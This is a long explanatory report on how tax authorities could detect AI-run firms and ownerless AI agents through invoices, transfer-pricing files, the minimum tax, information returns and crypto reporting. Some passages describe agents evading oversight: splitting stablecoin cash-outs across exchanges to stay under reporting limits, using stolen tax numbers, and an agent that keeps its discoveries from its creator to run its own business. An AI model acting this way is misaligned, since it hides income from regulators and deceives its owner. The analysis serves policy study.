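Invoices may not be specific enough to measure computing. A large cloud company can bill for data storage, web hosting and AI models together. A firm that rents its agents from a platform such as Polsia might receive an invoice for a software subscription, and the payment to the company behind the model would appear only in the platform's records.

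China's tax administration already tracks companies' spending on digital technology across the whole economy. Chen (2026) reported in *China Issued Over USD63.8 Trillion in E-Invoices Last Year* that Chinese businesses issued 19 billion e-invoices in 2025, which made up 91% of all invoices by number and 98% by value. According to Xinhua's *China's tech innovation momentum strengthens in first 2 months of 2026* (2026), the administration's data showed that companies spent 10.8% more on digital technology in January and February than a year earlier.

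That category presumably includes much besides AI, such as accounting software for human bookkeepers. It also measures spending, so the figure wouldn't change if companies used twice as much computing at half the price. Officials could get closer to AI-run businesses by checking whether spending was growing faster among buyers without a payroll than among those with one.

The administration also publishes sales figures for AI-related industries. Chinese sales of integrated circuits rose by 54.4% in the first four months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's invoice data shows sales surge in AI-related sectors* (2026). This is good evidence of a boom in chip sales, but the buyers may use the chips in anything from data centres to cars.

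Tax receipts would be a worse guide than invoice values. 邹 (2026), an analyst at a Peking University think tank, estimates that each 1% of growth in China's digital economy from 2018 to 2025 raised VAT revenue by only 0.2%, partly because some stages of collecting and processing data go untaxed. The estimate uses a broad definition that puts the digital economy at almost a quarter of GDP, so it may not hold for AI-run firms. But an analyst who relied on VAT revenue could easily underestimate their growth.

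### How an agent might trade

Invoices could also reveal habits that are unusual for a human manager. The three patterns below are inferences from how agents and invoicing work, not from tests with known AI-run businesses.

An agent can work at any hour and may have no reason to avoid paperwork, so it might generate many small invoices, including at night. Sale times are nearly useless for detecting this, because any online shop's software can issue an invoice at 3 a.m. Purchase times are more informative, but the supplier writes the invoice and may date it when the goods leave the warehouse. The number of separate purchases is a better measure than the hour, and Mona's repeated orders from one supplier would stand out on it.

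Agents may also change suppliers more often. A human manager who has found a decent wholesaler usually stays, since asking 50 others for a price takes days. An agent could ask all of them every week. An analyst could calculate what share of a firm's monthly spending goes to suppliers it had not used in the previous six months. If that share were 60% at one gift shop and 10% at most others, the difference would be hard to explain by chance. The analyst would have to leave out new firms, because all their suppliers are new. Companies set up for VAT fraud also change trading partners quickly, so a list of firms that switch often would probably include some fraudulent ones.

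Trade among AI-run businesses could be the most revealing pattern if agents come to prefer suppliers that answer instantly and accept orders through software. Suppose a test flags firms that make 6% of an industry's sales. If these firms chose suppliers within the industry at random, about 6% of their purchases from the industry would be from one another. A share of 30% would suggest a network, possibly of AI-run firms. But companies with the same owner also trade with each other, as do fraudsters who pass invoices round in a circle.

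The network measure also depends on how accurately the first test flags AI-run firms. In the earlier example of 10,000 gift shops, only one in seven flagged shops was AI-run, so most links between flagged shops would connect two human-run businesses. Too few AI-run businesses are known to train a much better test. The measure would be more useful for following an industry over time than for identifying particular AI-run firms. It would also miss agents that swap services without charging or pay each other outside the invoicing system.

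### What the United States misses

Most US states tax retail sales instead. As Pomeranz notes, a VAT and a retail sales tax at the same rate can tax the same final value. But a state collects sales tax only on the final sale, where the buyer has no credit to claim, and the earlier sales between businesses create no matching tax records.

If the AI-run firm and its client were American, the client would deduct the $400,000 it paid for research as a business expense, usually without naming the firm on its return. If the firm were a corporation, the client generally wouldn't have to report the payment on an information return either. The IRS would receive a Form 1099-K only if the client paid by card or through a payment platform. If the client paid by ordinary bank transfer, the firm's own income tax return might be the only filing that recorded the sale.

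The spending on computing would be even harder to see. The provider reports its total revenue, not what each customer spent. The AI-run firm includes the $100,000 in its yearly costs, possibly under "other deductions", perhaps with insurance and legal fees. Many states don't tax cloud services, so their sales tax returns wouldn't help either. An auditor could ask for the invoices, but only after choosing the firm for some other reason.

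American officials therefore can't routinely calculate any of the signals that depend on who bought what from whom. They also couldn't repeat Ecuador's check of a firm's sales against its customers' purchases, except for payments that information returns cover. The United States does have the advantage that several of the largest AI and cloud companies are based there. A rule requiring them to report each business customer's yearly spending would recover the computing signal without a VAT, although Congress or the IRS would first have to create that rule.

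## Reading transfer-pricing and country-by-country reports

An invoice for computing is harder to interpret when the buyer and the provider belong to the same group, because the group sets the price. A multinational can have one subsidiary own its AI agents, another run the servers and a third sell the products. Tax authorities collect reports to check the prices these subsidiaries charge each other, and they could use the same reports to spot a subsidiary that earns a lot with hardly any staff.

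### What a country-by-country report contains

The €750 million threshold for filing a country-by-country report applies to the whole group's revenue in the previous year, so a report can cover very small subsidiaries. Some countries set the threshold in their own currency, and in the United States it is $850 million.

The OECD's *Country-by-country reporting statistics* (2026) lists what a multinational group reports for each country: revenue from outside customers, revenue from its own companies, profit, tax, capital, accumulated earnings, employees and tangible assets. The group also picks each company's main activities from a list of 13, which includes manufacturing, sales, and holding or managing intellectual property but doesn't mention AI. Country-by-country reports leave out wages, so an analyst can't use them to calculate a payroll ratio.

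The money and headcount figures are totals for each country, which can hide an unusual company. Suppose a subsidiary with 12 employees and €600 million of revenue is in the same country as a sales company with 488 employees and €150 million. The report would show 500 employees and €750 million, or €1.5 million per employee.

High revenue per employee would not look strange in a country where multinationals book a lot of profit. The OECD classes 29 jurisdictions as investment hubs because they hold foreign direct investment worth more than 150% of their GDP. Median revenue per employee in these hubs was $1,811,000 in 2023, compared with $477,000 in high-income countries and $211,000 in middle-income ones. Multinationals reported 25% of their foreign profits in the hubs but only 6% of their foreign employees. The OECD considers the high ratios at least partly a sign of profit shifting, and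 2023 was too early for AI agents to explain them.

### How the rules assign profit

Transfer-pricing rules require companies in the same group to charge each other what independent companies would have agreed, which tax lawyers call the arm's length principle. *Taxing Collaborative Software Engineering* (2023) gives the example of a German and a Swedish company that belong to one group and build software together. If the Swedish company paid too much for the German company's code, profit would move to Germany, and the Swedish tax authority could adjust the price. According to the OECD (2025), 117 jurisdictions with 96% of world GDP have written the principle into law.

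To find the right price, an official has to know what each company does. A company that runs a warehouse for the group earns a modest, steady return, while the company that takes the main business risks keeps the remaining profit or bears the loss. Groups therefore have a reason to write contracts that place the risk, and the profit, in a low-tax country.

The OECD's Transfer Pricing Guidelines give more weight to what companies do than to what their contracts promise. In 2017 the OECD expanded the guidance on risk from six paragraphs to 51, according to International Tax Review's *Developments in applying the TP risk allocation framework*, and added a six-step test. An official identifies the important risks, reads the contracts to see which company accepts them, finds out which company manages them in practice, checks whether the contracts match the practice, reassigns the risks if they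 don't, and then sets the price.

A company controls a risk if it can decide whether to take it and how to respond to it, and actually makes those decisions. It must also be able to afford the loss. It can hire someone else to manage the risk from day to day if it sets the objectives, checks the results and can end the arrangement. Setting general policy or signing off decisions made elsewhere doesn't count as control.

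The Guidelines have a related test for intangibles such as patents, brands and software, based on which companies develop, enhance, maintain, protect and exploit them (DEMPE). Suppose a company owns a patent and pays €100 million for the research behind it, but has nobody able to judge whether the research is worth funding. It should earn no more than a risk-free return, perhaps €3 million a year if the safe interest rate is 3%. The rest of the profit belongs to the companies whose people did the work and controlled the risk. According to Chambers' *Transfer Pricing 2026* (2026), a legal guide, courts in Europe and elsewhere increasingly decide cases this way and don't treat routine marketing or administration as enough to earn a share.

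### When an agent makes the decision

These tests become hard to apply when the decision-maker is software. In a hypothetical furniture group, an agent sets prices for all of Europe. A Singapore company owns the agent, a Finnish company hosts it in a data centre, a team at the German parent sets its limits, and a French company owns the stock and bears any loss on it. In March the agent cuts the price of garden chairs by 15%, and the group earns an extra €10 million, to which each of the four companies has some claim.

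| Company | Basis of its claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, which owns the agent | Legal title to the software | Title alone earns very little |
| Finland, which hosts it | The agent runs on its servers | Hosting is usually a routine service with a small mark-up |
| Germany, which sets its limits | Its people decide what the agent may do and can stop it | The claim fails if nobody there really supervises the agent |
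| France, which bears the loss | It would have paid for a bad price cut | It has no say over the agent |

The current rules probably favour Germany, by analogy with a company that hires an outside manager. If the German team reviews the agent's results every week and sometimes changes the maximum discount, it is making real decisions about the risk. But if the team set a 20% maximum two years ago and has not looked since, it is closer to setting general policy, and Germany's claim is much weaker.

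A limit on each order doesn't show how much the agent can commit in total. The agent might approve orders of up to €5 million while people in Germany approve anything larger. If it places 400 orders of €1 million each, it commits €400 million without any person's approval, and the record of human approvals would cover only a small part of the group's risk.

For software, the right to profit depends on which company improves it. If the agent rewrites its own pricing model, it is doing the development and enhancement that used to show where a group's engineers were. The Singapore company could claim the resulting profit if its staff test the changes and reject the bad ones, but it would have a weaker claim if they merely approve everything the agent proposes.

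An official could conclude that no company both controlled the risk and had the money to bear it. Under the Guidelines, this is an exceptional case, and the tax authority has to work out what independent companies would have agreed. AI-run subsidiaries could make it fairly common. Market prices would offer limited help because companies customise much of their software. AI also speeds up development, so price comparisons need more frequent updates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Here’s How Businesses Can Handle AI Content and Transfer Pricing*.

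### What the OECD, the UN and tax specialists have said

Collier and van Elzelingen (2026) address this most directly in *AI and the Reliance on Decision-Making Tests in the Income Allocation Rules*. They point out that the income allocation rules don't expressly require a human to make important business decisions. But the rules assume that someone identifiable makes them in a particular country, and AI exposes how much they depend on that assumption.

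Practitioners have encountered the same problem in transfer pricing. In *The Impact of AI Tools on Transfer Pricing and Value Creation*, Branco, Braukmann and colleagues (2026) ask how to divide profit when "significant people functions" become "less human". They focus on groups that use AI in an existing business. Because some AI investments will fail, they also focus on which company in the group controls the investment risk. TaxTalk's *Transfer Pricing in the AI Era* argues that the DEMPE test must adapt to autonomous systems.

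The OECD appears not to have decided how its tests apply to agents. In its December 2025 review, it called the Guidelines "relevant and critical" for dividing profits fairly, but warned that growing reluctance to compromise could delay or prevent necessary updates. A quick answer on AI is therefore unlikely. In June 2026 the OECD proposed new guidance on services between companies in a group, but it does not intend the changes to alter the general principles (OECD, 2026).

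Work at the UN is at an earlier stage. A note for the UN Tax Committee (2025) offered options for guidance on tax administrations' own use of AI. The committee took up two somewhat more relevant projects in March 2026. One of its subgroups will consider whether the UN's model tax treaty adequately covers services that involve AI, according to RegFollower (2026), a tax news service. The committee also agreed to draft transfer-pricing guidance for the technology sector, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UN Tax Group to Target Tech in Transfer Pricing Guidance* (2026). Either project could address who controls an agent's risks, but neither has to.

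### Twelve employees and €600 million of revenue

Suppose a group has only one company in a country, and its country-by-country report shows €600 million of revenue, €200 million of profit and 12 employees there. Revenue per employee is €50 million, roughly thirty times the median in investment hubs. AI agents might be running the company's trading, but a conventional patent-holding company could report the same figures.

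The split between revenue from outside customers and revenue from related companies would sometimes help distinguish an AI-run company from a patent-holding company. A patent-holding company often earns most of its revenue as royalties from the rest of its group, while an AI-run online retailer would sell to the public. But an AI-run company that sets prices and places orders for its affiliates also earns its revenue inside the group. It might even report the same main activity as a patent-holding company, since its agents' software is intellectual property.

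Earlier reports could show how the company reached 12 employees. If it had 900 three years ago and about the same revenue, something else now does the departed employees' work, or the work moved elsewhere. A company that has had 12 employees and steady royalties since 2016 is much less interesting. A new company's figures are weak evidence either way, because a group can move its patents into such a company and give it huge revenue within a year.

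The next place to look is the written transfer-pricing file, which has two parts. The master file describes the whole group, including what drives its profit, which intangibles matter and where it manages research. The local file covers one company's management, contracts and dealings with its affiliates. The table shows how the two companies' files might differ, based on inference.

| Part of the file | Patent-holding company | AI-run company |
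|---|---|---|
| List of intangibles | Patents and licences | Agent software, data and access to AI models |
| Payments within the group | Royalties received, research fees paid | Fees for pricing or purchasing received, computing costs paid |
| Contracts | Licences to use each patent | Authority to trade for affiliates, possibly with limits for the agents |
| Organisation chart | Lawyers and licensing managers, with researchers elsewhere | A few engineers and supervisors, with no buyers or pricing staff anywhere |
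| Account of who makes decisions | Named people choose research projects and licence terms | Software makes most decisions and people handle exceptions |

The organisation chart and the account of decisions are the most useful parts of a transfer-pricing file. The file could include a written description of how the business makes its decisions, which no invoice or payroll report contains. If the company changes 4,000 prices a day and nobody in the group has the job of setting them, an official has a good reason to ask what is setting them.

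However, the group writes this description to defend its tax bill. If it wants the €200 million taxed where the 12 employees work, it has to show that they control the risks, so it will probably exaggerate their role. A tax authority that wants to tax the profit in Germany will look for people there who control the risks. Neither side has much to gain by arguing that no person made the decisions.

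Supporting evidence could correct some of this bias. The OECD's June proposal recommends call minutes, emails, internal memos and IT tickets as proof that one company provided a service to another, according to Bloomberg Government's *OECD Transfer Pricing Update Stirs Concern About Data Demands* (2026). An agent doing a purchasing department's work may leave system records and the occasional ticket from an engineer who fixed it, rather than years of emails between named people. Because an agent can write a convincing memo, the times of approvals and the people who gave them would be better evidence than the text.

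Tax authorities could use software to search these files for companies whose AI agents make the decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Transfer Pricing Enforcement Should Rouse MNEs to Act* (2026) predicts that algorithms will scan and flag transfer-pricing documents before auditors argue over them. Many countries collect the local file only on request, so an official has to choose the company first. The official could reasonably choose by revenue per employee, but should expect most of the companies chosen this way to be ordinary holding companies.

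### The payroll allowance in the minimum tax

The global minimum tax offers another yearly record of where people work. It applies a 15% minimum rate in each country to groups with at least €750 million of revenue in two of the previous four years. Before calculating the extra tax, a group subtracts an allowance for real activity in the country. For 2026 the allowance is 9.4% of payroll costs plus 7.4% of the value of tangible assets. Both rates fall to 5% by 2033.

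If the 12 employees cost €100,000 each, the payroll part comes to about €113,000, which is tiny compared with €200 million of profit. The calculation also includes payroll costs, which the country-by-country report lacks, and dividing them by headcount gives average pay. Twelve people who cost €1 million each might be star traders who make the decisions, while twelve who cost €40,000 each are unlikely to be running a €600 million business by themselves.

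Replacing staff with agents reduces the allowance, but not by enough to discourage it. A company that dismisses 400 people who cost €24 million a year loses about €2.3 million of allowance. If its local tax rate is 9%, it pays an extra 6% on that amount, or roughly €135,000. If it also bought €50 million of servers in the same country, it would gain €3.7 million of allowance, more than it lost. A company that uses cloud services instead generally gets no allowance for them. An analyst should therefore look at the payroll part of the allowance separately, since the total could rise even as staff are cut.

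The record has gaps because some groups qualify for a simplified test based on country-by-country data and never calculate the allowance. A January 2026 agreement also exempts groups with American parents from much of the system, though not from other countries' domestic versions of the tax. The tax itself may also cause a fall in payroll. According to Financier Worldwide's *Transfer pricing* (2026), multinationals are reviewing and sometimes restructuring how they distribute their products as the new rules take effect.

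### Coverage and delay

These reports are most useful for large groups that move work between countries. If a group closes a support office in Manila and its Irish subsidiary's profit rises, each country's payroll and VAT data show only part of the change, while the country-by-country report shows both parts. Large multinationals also provide much of the corporate tax revenue, an average of 44.5% across 60 jurisdictions in 2023, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026).

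Even for these groups, the figures are too coarse to show gradual change. The average American group in the OECD's data had 23,578 employees. If it replaced 500 of them with agents, its headcount would fall by about 2%, a drop that could just as easily come from selling a factory.

A report for 2026 is normally due by the end of 2027, and the parent's tax authority has until the end of March 2028 to send it to other countries. The minimum tax return for 2026 is generally due by the same date. A subsidiary that handed its trading to agents in January 2026 could operate for more than two years before a foreign official saw its headcount. The public has to wait longer, since the OECD released its 2023 statistics in July 2026 and at that pace would release the 2026 figures in mid-2029. Large groups active in the EU must now publish some of their country figures within twelve months of the end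 of the year, which will let outsiders calculate revenue per employee for individual groups.

A change in the published ratio over time may come from new groups entering the data. The number of groups in the OECD's statistics rose from 3,628 in 2016 to 8,985 in 2023, partly because more countries joined. Tax authorities hold the original reports and could follow the same groups from year to year, within the confidentiality rules on exchanged data.

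Small firms are missing from country-by-country reports. Skyfall's three businesses, Andon Labs' shop and café, and the companies on Polsia are all far below the reporting threshold. A thousand unrelated AI-run firms with €700,000 of sales each would together have €700 million, and none would file a report.

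## Finding AI agents that are paid but file no tax return

Unlike a firm that is too small for a country-by-country report, an ownerless agent has no tax number and files no returns. If it earns money, an official can learn about it only from someone who paid it, sold it something or handled its money.

The official would also struggle to tell an ownerless agent from one whose owner is hiding, because in both cases money reaches an account or a digital wallet and nobody declares it. Hidden owners, who are ordinary tax evaders using a new tool, are probably much more common than ownerless agents.

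### Giving up an AI and keeping its services

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *We're putting chatbots to work; that ought to be taxed*, asked what would happen if AI agents could work tax-free. Agents can already create other agents, so some AI income may have no human or corporate owner. An owner could also create this situation deliberately by paying for an agent, deducting the cost as a business expense, telling the agent what to do, and then renouncing ownership while still using its services. Cowen thought that progress on alignment, or getting AI to do what people want, would make the problem larger, because owners can safely give up an agent only if it will keep serving them.

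Cowen also considered taxing the agents themselves, which would then file their own returns. People might owe a gift tax on the services they receive from an AI, but he doubted that the IRS could find and value those gifts. He expected the problem to be small in the short run.

Renouncing an agent saves its owner tax only if the agent earns money from other people and spends it on the owner. A business that uses its own agent for bookkeeping already owes no tax on the bookkeeping, so renouncing the agent would save nothing. If the agent replaced an outside bookkeeper who charged $60,000, the business also loses that deduction, so its taxable profit rises. Suppose instead that an agent makes $60,000 a year selling research and spends the money on its former owner's holidays. At a 30% tax rate, renouncing the agent would save $18,000. But someone who still directs an agent and enjoys its profit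 would have trouble persuading a court that they no longer own it.

Cowen's other concern was that untaxed agents would have an advantage over people and firms that pay tax. Its size depends on the tax. A seller with a 10% profit margin that avoids a 21% corporate tax can cut its prices by only about 2%. With VAT at 20%, a consumer who would pay a registered seller €120 might pay an untaxed agent €100, although the agent couldn't reclaim the VAT on its own purchases. A business customer, who can claim back the €20, would save nothing. Agents that avoid tax would therefore gain most by selling to consumers, whose purchases leave the weakest VAT records.

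### Companies without members

An agent might also, in effect, own itself through a company. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, the law professor Shawn Bayern (2014) argued that Bitcoin lets software do business without a bank or a person behind it. He proposed giving such software the legal form of a limited liability company (LLC), a type of American company whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules.

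*Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) explains how this would work. A person forms an LLC with an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a program decides. The person then withdraws, leaving no members. More than twenty states base their law on a uniform act that dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but the operating agreement can change or remove that rule. New York allows 180 days or any other period the agreement sets. The program could then own property, sign contracts and sue in the company's name.

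Bayern questions whether anyone would bring a case against this arrangement, though lawyers often reply that a court would call it absurd. Someone who sold a house to the company has received the money, and the company didn't have to show its operating agreement first. A court would also find it hard to draw a line, because a program is almost as free when one human member has the formal power to overrule it but never uses it.

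The law professor Frank Fagan (2026) is less certain in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*. He thinks such entities are likely to be prohibited and that their status after the first 90 days is unclear. However, his reading of the uniform act gives Bayern some support, because the act lists grounds for dissolution that an agreement can't remove, and having no members isn't one of them. Corporations are less promising because Delaware and other states require directors to be natural persons.

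A company without members would still be visible to the IRS if it applied for an employer identification number, because the application names a responsible person. It is less clear who would owe the tax, because by default the member of a one-member LLC reports its profit. After the member leaves, there may be no obvious tax return on which to report the profit. If the founder had chosen to have the LLC taxed as a corporation before leaving, the company itself would owe the tax, and an agent could file an accurate return for it even though nobody owned it.

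### Finding an owner

Fagan answers Cowen by assigning every agent an owner. If someone can trace an agent to its creator, Fagan would apply accession, the rule that a cow's owner also owns her calf. His example is a company called Parent that builds an agent to find gaps between existing patents and tells it to make a profit. The agent keeps some discoveries to itself and starts a second business selling medical software based on them. Fagan would give that business to Parent because the business's success depends on what Parent created. Parent would also have less reason to build useful agents if it could lose their earnings this way.

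Other agents may have no traceable creator. A company might lose track of an agent, another agent might create one without leaving any identifying information, or the creator might design it to be anonymous. Fagan compares these agents to wild animals, which generally belong to whoever captures them. By this analogy, a company should own an agent that runs on its private server, much as landowners can claim bees on their land. If the agent runs in the cloud, the first person to gain decrypted access and take control should own it. The new owner would then be responsible for the agent's taxes and any harm it caused.

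Fagan suggests that a government or charity pay a bounty when capturing an agent costs more than the agent is worth. He opposes automatic government ownership because officials without competitors would have little reason to hurry.

### Capturing an agent on a rented server

First possession would be hard to apply to an agent that rents its computing. Suppose an agent runs on a cloud company's server, sends requests to an AI provider's model and keeps its earnings in a digital wallet. To an outsider, it looks like any other customer of the cloud company. Anyone who did find it would generally commit a crime by breaking into its account. Fagan acknowledges in a footnote that cloud contracts and hacking laws forbid this, and suggests that lawmakers could allow it for untraceable AI. But such an exception would endanger everyone else's accounts, because a hacker could claim to have thought an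 account was ownerless.

The cloud company can reach the agent lawfully. Fagan gives the company no special claim to the agent because it doesn't control the agent's code and has no more incentive than anyone else to improve it. But the company does control the machine, so it can see whether the customer pays, suspend the account and often copy the stored files. In practice, it would be the only serious competitor in the race to take over the agent. Some servers encrypt their memory so that even the cloud company can't read it. The company could switch off an agent on such a server but couldn't take it over, and any money in the agent's wallet might be lost to everyone.

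A captured agent may also be less useful than Fagan expects. The AI provider owns the model and charges for each use, so whoever captures the agent might get only some code, a file of notes and the key to the wallet. The easiest way to profit would be to empty the wallet and delete the agent, which would leave no business to tax.

Another difficulty is whether the captor should have to pay the agent's past taxes. If so, some agents wouldn't be worth claiming. If not, a hidden owner could start again with a clean record by asking a friend to "capture" the agent.

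Tax revenue would rarely cover the cost of a bounty. Suppose an agent makes $6,000 a year and would sell for $10,000, but finding and decrypting it costs $20,000. The bounty would have to exceed $10,000 for a hunter to profit. At a 21% tax rate, the agent would owe $1,260 a year, so the government would need almost eight years to recover $10,000. Bounties make more sense for agents that do serious damage, such as by hacking or manipulating markets, which Fagan also discusses.

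Accession may be more useful than Fagan suggests, even in the cloud, because somebody usually opened the account and gave the cloud company contact details and a way to pay. A tax authority with the legal power to ask for those details would probably find an owner faster than a bounty hunter.

### Who has to report an agent's income

Businesses besides cloud companies know something about the agents they deal with. Most American information returns describe the recipient of a payment, so they are more likely to record an agent's sales than its purchases.

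Card payments have the most complete reporting. According to the IRS's *Form 1099-K FAQs* (2025), a card processor must report a seller's card takings of any amount. Payment apps and online marketplaces have to report only sellers with more than $20,000 of payments and more than 200 transactions, although some states set lower limits. If an agent sold 150 research reports through an app for $1,000 each, it would receive $150,000, and federal rules would not require the app to report it.

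Businesses that pay an independent contractor by other means may have to file Form 1099-NEC. The IRS's *Instructions for Forms 1099-MISC and 1099-NEC* (2026) set the reporting minimum at $2,000 for 2026. If an agent did $1,900 of work for each of 50 clients and they paid by bank transfer, it would earn $95,000 without any client having to report it. The rule doesn't apply to people paying for personal services, such as wedding planning.

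When an agent hires human contractors, this rule requires the agent's business to file the form, but a business that files nothing won't file this either. The contractors must still declare what they earned, but their returns generally don't have to identify each client. If the agent hires them through a marketplace, the marketplace may report their earnings to the IRS, but only the marketplace's internal records link those earnings to the agent's account.

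Europe's rules for marketplaces are stricter on services. Bloomberg Tax's *Complying With EU’s DAC7 Reporting Directive* explains that platforms must report sellers who live or are established in the EU. The tax software company Quaderno notes that the exemption for people who sell only a few goods does not cover services, including tasks done entirely online, so a platform would have to report a seller who earned €50 for writing one product description. But the rules define a seller as an individual, a company or a legal arrangement, and an AI agent with no owner may be none of these.

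In the United States, brokers report crypto sales to the IRS on Form 1099-DA. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 1099-DA*, a broker can generally leave out a customer who sells no more than $10,000 of stablecoins for dollars in a year. Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. The limit applies to each broker separately, so an agent could cash out $9,000 of stablecoins at each of three exchanges without being reported. Companies that process crypto payments can leave out customers who spend up to $600 a year, not counting stablecoins covered by the $10,000 rule. Companies that only supply wallet software, which lets users hold their own keys, don't have to report.

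Outside the United States, many governments have adopted the OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, which requires crypto companies to report their customers' transactions so that tax authorities can exchange the data. As of March 2026, 76 jurisdictions had announced plans to exchange data under it. The European Commission's *DAC8*, a guide to the EU version, says companies had to start collecting the data on 1 January 2026. EU authorities will exchange the first year's data by 30 September 2027. The law firm Sorainen's *New reporting requirements for the crypto-asset sector to the State Tax Inspectorate* describes Lithuania's rules, which cover exchanges, transfers and settlements above $50,000.

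| Who deals with the agent | Reporting duty in December 2026 | Minimum | What the record would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud or AI company | None on each customer's spending | Not applicable | The agent's computing bill |
| US bank | Form 1099-INT for interest | $10 a year | Sales income paid into the account |
| US card processor | Form 1099-K | None | Anything the agent buys by card |
| US marketplace or payment app | Form 1099-K | More than $20,000 and more than 200 transactions | A few large sales or many tiny ones |
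| US business client | Form 1099-NEC | $2,000 a year | Smaller jobs and most payments to corporations |
| US crypto broker | Form 1099-DA | Usually more than $10,000 a year for stablecoins sold for dollars | Transfers between wallets that users control |
| EU marketplace | Yearly report on each seller | None for services; 30 sales or more than €2,000 for goods | Sales through the agent's own website |
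| EU crypto company | Yearly report on each user, first due in 2027 | None for exchanges; $50,000 for some payments | Payments that bypass crypto companies |
| Human contractor | The contractor's own tax return | Depends on the country | Usually the agent's identity |

An agent without a tax number would attract attention at many of these points. If a payee doesn't provide a number, an American payer generally has to withhold 24% of any reportable payment and send it to the IRS, so the government would be collecting tax from an earner it couldn't identify. In Lithuania, according to Sorainen, crypto customers get two reminders and 60 days to provide missing information. If they still don't provide it, EU rules require the crypto company to block their reportable transactions.

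To avoid these checks, an agent might use a real person's tax number without permission. That person could then receive a Form 1099-K for $80,000 of sales they knew nothing about, and would have a strong reason to complain. Most such complaints would come from ordinary identity theft, but some could be an early sign of agents using stolen tax numbers.

### What the United States stopped collecting

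Recent American decisions have reduced the number of these records. In 2021, Congress lowered the Form 1099-K threshold for payment apps and marketplaces to $600. The IRS delayed the change and planned to phase it in, starting with $5,000 for 2024, according to Kiplinger's *The IRS 1099-K Threshold Rule to Know for Tax Season*. A law passed in July 2025 retroactively restored the old limits of $20,000 and 200 transactions (IRS, 2025). The same law raised the Form 1099-NEC threshold from $600 to $2,000 for payments made from 2026, and the threshold will rise with inflation after that, according to a notice in the Federal Register. Under the $600 threshold, all 50 clients in the earlier example would have had to report their $1,900 payments.

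Congress also repealed a rule on decentralised finance, in which people trade crypto through software without handing it to a company. From 2027, the rule would have made companies that help people use such software report their customers' sales. President Trump signed the repeal on 10 April 2025. According to Thomson Reuters' *DeFi Crypto Regs Officially Removed*, the Treasury removed the rule from the regulations that July. The repeal also bars the IRS from issuing a similar rule, according to Cooley's *Congress Repeals Digital Asset Regulations Applicable to Decentralized Finance Platforms* (2025).

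The House Ways and Means Committee's *President Trump Signs Ways & Means Resolution* (2025) argued that these businesses don't act as true intermediaries or collect the information the rule required, and quoted a former IRS commissioner who said the new filings would "overwhelm the agency". Fox Rothschild's *Crypto platforms are relieved for now of the duty to report user* (2025) reported critics' warnings that the repeal could cost the government nearly $4 billion. The committee had a reasonable point about the burden, but an agent can now trade through this software without creating an information return.

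In August 2026, the Treasury permanently exempted American companies from reporting who owns or controls them, the change most relevant to Bayern's companies. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) says the government will also delete the information it already holds on US persons. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026) says the rule took effect on 14 August. Under the original requirements, a company would have had to report a change of ownership within 30 days, including the departure of an LLC's last member. The IRS still requires companies to report a new responsible person within 60 days, but a company that wanted to hide the change could leave the old name on file.

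### How agents pay

An agent with one of the new corporate cards is fairly easy to trace to an owner, because the card company has checked the business that holds the account.

Using stablecoins doesn't require an account with a company. A digital wallet is essentially a pair of cryptographic keys. The public key identifies where to send money, and the private key authorises spending. An agent can create the keys itself in less than a second and receive payments without showing anyone an identity document.

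Coinbase, an American crypto exchange, backs a system called x402 that lets software pay for online services this way. An agent requests something from a website, such as a weather forecast, and the website replies with a price and a wallet address. The agent signs a payment and repeats its request, and the website sends the forecast once it has confirmed the payment. The seller doesn't need to know who owns the agent or whether it has an owner.

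The amounts are small so far. *The $28 Trillion Mirage*, by BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells blockchain infrastructure, reports that x402 had handled about $50 million by 21 April 2026, across more than 165 million transactions and about 69,000 active agents, or roughly $725 per agent. On a typical day, x402 handled about $28,000, with an average payment of around 20 cents. The investment firm OKX Ventures found that daily transactions had fallen by 92% between December 2025 and March 2026, and that about half of them were attempts to inflate the numbers. Agents spent all this money, and the sellers who received it may be ordinary companies that report it as revenue.

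### Why stablecoin volume is misleading

Stablecoin transfers don't show that AI agents already run a large economy, although people often cite their much bigger total as evidence. Users moved $28 trillion of stablecoins in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the trade publication Stablecoin Insider that BlockEden cites. Bots made about 76% of those transfers by value, but a bot in this sense can be any automated program. Most of them do routine financial work, such as moving funds between exchanges or taking advantage of small price differences, and programs like these existed long before AI agents could run a shop.

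Transfer totals also count the same money repeatedly. If a trading firm moves $1 million between its own wallets 30 times a day, it adds almost $11 billion to the yearly total without buying or selling anything.

The most useful original data come from a January 2026 white paper by Boston Consulting Group and Allium, a company that analyses blockchain records. They started with about $62 trillion of stablecoin transfers in 2025 and removed internal transfers, exchange activity and bots, which left $4.2 trillion. Payments for goods, wages, remittances and business bills came to between $350 billion and $550 billion, less than 1% of the original total. Even this range includes payments by people and companies as well as agents, so it can't be used to estimate what agents earn.

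The crypto investment firm DWF Ventures estimates that about 19% of all blockchain transactions come from "automated and agentic activity", but this figure doesn't separate AI agents from simple trading programs either. BlockEden suggests that genuine commerce by autonomous agents might reach $5 billion to $15 billion in 2026, but it doesn't show how it got that range. The low end is 100 times the total x402 had handled by April. Agents use other payment systems too, but the range is probably best treated as a guess.

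An official would learn more from payments between unrelated wallets for identifiable goods or services. Blockchains make these payments public, but don't show what they were for or who controls the wallets. Crypto companies' reports could identify some of the people who control them, so the loss of reporting on decentralised trading matters more than the headline figure in the trillions.

### Evidence of ownerless agents earning money

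There is no confirmed public case of an ownerless agent that earns enough to support itself. Andon Labs, Skyfall and Listen Labs all own the agents that run their businesses.

Crypto platforms report larger numbers, but these don't show that the agents lack owners. Virtuals Protocol, a platform for creating and trading AI agents, claimed that its 18,000 agents had generated $479 million of "agentic gross domestic product". One trading agent accounted for almost half of this, and the top three for about 85%. According to BlockEden, the figure for these three is the money they handled, not what they earned. If an agent swaps $1,000 of one token for another and charges $3, the platform can count the full $1,000. Virtuals' own daily revenue fell from about $1 million in January 2025 to $35,000 in late February 2026.

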